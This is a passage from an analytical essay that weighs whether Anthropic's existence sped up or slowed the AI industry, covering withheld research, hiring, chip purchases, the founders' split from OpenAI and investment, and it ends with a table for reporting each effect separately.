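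Amodei had withheld ideas before. In 2016, according to the Wall Street Journal reporting in To Vima (2026), he and Karnofsky argued against telling the general public how powerful AI might soon become, and Amodei wanted to tell the government first. Around the time the transformer appeared, he argued in a document that a "big blob of compute" mattered more than clever design, and showed the document to only a few people. He told Patel that he was partly inspired by Leo Szilard, the physicist who kept early work on the nuclear chain reaction secret. He still had not published the document by 2023, but doubted that anyone would learn anything new from it. Any delay it caused had therefore ended within about six years, and probably much sooner, since OpenAI published its scaling laws in January 2020.

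Little is public about how Anthropic has applied the policy since. The 2023 text was still on its website in July 2026, which is weak evidence that the company still follows it. There is less evidence of the care it promised over demonstrations. Tech Brew notes that Anthropic boasted in early 2026 that its product Cowork had more or less written its own code. Rivals can learn from such a boast what is now possible, even if it reveals no method.

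An estimate can easily count withheld research as slowing the industry when it may speed it up. Withholding research slows rivals down compared with a world in which Anthropic published everything, but it has no direct effect on them compared with a world without Anthropic, because they don't have the research in either case. Anthropic can still use the research to build a better Claude, which puts pressure on rivals.

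### Staff, chips and money

Patel asked Amodei in 2023 whether Anthropic was drawing people into AI who would otherwise have gone into physics or finance. Amodei said the company might have 30 or 40 physicists. He listed drawing people into the field as a side effect of building frontier models, along with "causing GPUs to exist" (GPUs are the chips used to train the models). He said a lot of this would have happened anyway, because machine learning had become the fashionable field that finance once was, but that "some of it wouldn't", and he didn't estimate how much.

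Economics offers a way to think about them. When a buyer who is a small part of the market orders more chips, the price rises a little. Manufacturers then make more, and other buyers make do with fewer. The share of the order that adds to the world's supply is

additional share = s / (s + d)

where s is the percentage by which production rises when the price goes up by 1%, and d is the percentage by which other buyers cut back. If factories are already at full capacity, s is zero, and every chip Anthropic buys is one that somebody else doesn't get. If s is 0.5 and d is 1, a third of the order is additional. Given a few years to build factories, s might rise to 2, and then two-thirds would be. So Anthropic's purchases may at first slow its rivals down and later leave the whole industry with more chips. These values are invented, and the answer for speed also depends on whether the buyers who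 lost out were AI laboratories or, say, video game players.

The same reasoning applies to staff. A physicist who would have gone to a hedge fund adds to AI research, while a researcher hired from OpenAI mostly moves it from one company to another. Karnofsky's prediction that competitors would find recruiting easier if Anthropic slowed down implies that Anthropic is keeping some people from them. (Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, another of Anthropic's founders, so the opinion comes from close to the company.)

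The founders' move is the most important case. To Vima's account makes it less likely that they would have stayed at OpenAI if they had not started a company. Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board, and that he couldn't work with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder. The two had already fought over whether Brockman could join the language-model project. Any estimate that assumes the founders would have continued their research at OpenAI must therefore also assume either that there was no quarrel or that it would have kept using up their time. Weise and Metz looked at several such splits and judged that each one created more competition and pushed the companies to go faster. That is plausible, but the split also left OpenAI without about a dozen experienced people for a while.

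Investment is even harder to trace. Anthropic and OpenAI were each worth more than $300 billion by early 2026, and in June both filed to sell shares to the public within about a week of each other. Some of Anthropic's investors would otherwise have backed OpenAI or another AI company, and some would have invested outside AI. Only the second group's money adds to total spending on AI, and public fundraising figures don't show how much came from each group.

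### How to report these effects

If an estimate combines the effects of competition, hiring and withheld work with the speed-up from RLHF or Constitutional AI, nobody can check the result. It is better to list each effect separately, with the comparison it depends on, whether it sped up or slowed the industry, and a range for its size.

| Effect | Compared with | Sign | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumours of Claude bring ChatGPT forward | No Anthropic | Faster | 0 to about 15 weeks for the product, perhaps more; roughly half a week to 8 weeks for AI as a whole |
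| Anthropic holds Claude back in 2022 | Releasing it in 2022 | Slower | "A few months" for the product, by Amodei's guess |
| Anthropic withholds capabilities research | Publishing it | Slower | Unknown outside the company |
| Claude Code leads OpenAI to put more into Codex | No Anthropic | Faster for programming tools, unclear overall | No estimate |
| Anthropic hires staff and buys chips | No Anthropic | Slower for rivals at first, probably faster for the industry later | No estimate |

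Only lines based on the same comparison can be added together. The second and third lines describe choices Anthropic made once it existed, so subtracting them from the first would credit the company with preventing a speed-up that could not have happened without it. If a line has no estimate, the estimator should keep it and mark it as unestimated, because deleting it has the same effect on the total as entering zero.
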